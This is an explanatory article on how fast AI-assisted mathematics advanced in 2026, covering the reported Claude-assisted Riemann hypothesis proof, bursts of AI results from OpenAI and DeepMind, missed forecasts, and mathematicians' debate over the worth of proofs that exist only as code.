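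By this measure the advance was enormous, but it came in steps. In August, Claude made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Christiano's prediction that slightly weaker achievements come first therefore held, though they came only weeks before the proof.

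It is too early to say how many new ideas the proof contains. Keating thought at first glance that it worked quite differently from the quasi-Riemann proof. Alpöge says that it combines two ideas from a simpler problem, one of them new, and derives from an older argument about a related hypothesis. He also expects most of the code to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. The 17 million lines may contain one large insight and a lot of routine work, or thousands of modest insights.

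### Bursts or a lasting increase

In the apple-picking model, a new AI system quickly solves the problems within its reach, and progress then returns to the pace of human work. OpenAI's announcements fit this pattern. Astra produced ten results on 1 August, and a later model produced hundreds on 6 October, most from a single prompt each, as Torres reports. Problems solved with a single prompt were already within the model's reach, so the company had little to gain by waiting.

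But an announcement may come long after a discovery. Companies often collect results and publish them together, and business reasons can affect the date. Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the Riemann proof in the week the company went public, and did so the day after the listing. New models have also appeared so often that a burst of discoveries has had little time to fade.

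A cleaner test would be to rerun DeepMind's May agent, with the same budget, on the 344 of 353 problems it left unsolved. If it solved almost none of them, the remaining problems would probably be beyond its ability. If it solved another eight or nine, more copies of the same agent would still be worth paying for.

The Riemann proof fits the simple model less well, because human and AI work depended on each other. Alpöge spent months with Claude, choosing the approach and steering the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied steps that he had not yet mastered. If expert guidance can bring a problem within an AI system's reach, solving could continue after the easy problems run out. The follow-up to the unit distance proof also supports this, because one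 AI result made other problems easier for humans.

The Millennium Prize Problems give a rough idea of how much the rate has changed. Six were open at the start of 2026. If each had the 117-year half-life that Bergal estimated for conjectures, mathematicians would solve one about every 28 years. Between 8 September and 20 November, AI contributed to apparent solutions of two of them and of half of a third problem. Luck can't plausibly explain that, even if the Clay Mathematics Institute later finds fault with one of the solutions. But these problems may have happened to suit AI, and the others may take much longer to solve.

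The proof came sooner than forecasters expected. A week earlier, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that humans and AI might prove it by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.

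Some predictions, by contrast, were too high. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected at least a million solved problems by the end of 2026, starting from about 1,000 a month. Reaching that total by December would have required the monthly number to grow more than fivefold every month. By late November, the public total of problems solved since September was in the hundreds.

### What mathematicians think it is worth

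Mathematicians disagree more about how much the proofs add than about whether they are correct. On 3 September, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* as an example of how AI could damage a field. A company might run an enormous search in private and announce the answer, which would technically solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution five days later. In November, Tao ranked new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only as code.

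Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way. Calegari's view was that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. Litt had bet at even odds that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.

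This dispute affects how one measures the jump. Almost every expert already believed the hypothesis, and many papers had assumed it, so confirming it changes few expectations. James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true. If an insight is something people can use elsewhere, its size will depend on what they extract from the code over the next few years.

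Reading a proof may take longer than producing one. Bloom says that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked, and that no human will ever read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on formal proof, also doubted in July that AI could choose good questions. He found the ones it proposed boring, obviously true or obviously false.

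AI has changed what human mathematicians work on, much as the arrival of Soviet mathematicians did. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because there is no longer any point. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and does mathematics in his spare time, has become more productive. He turns ideas from AI into simpler and more general proofs. In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.
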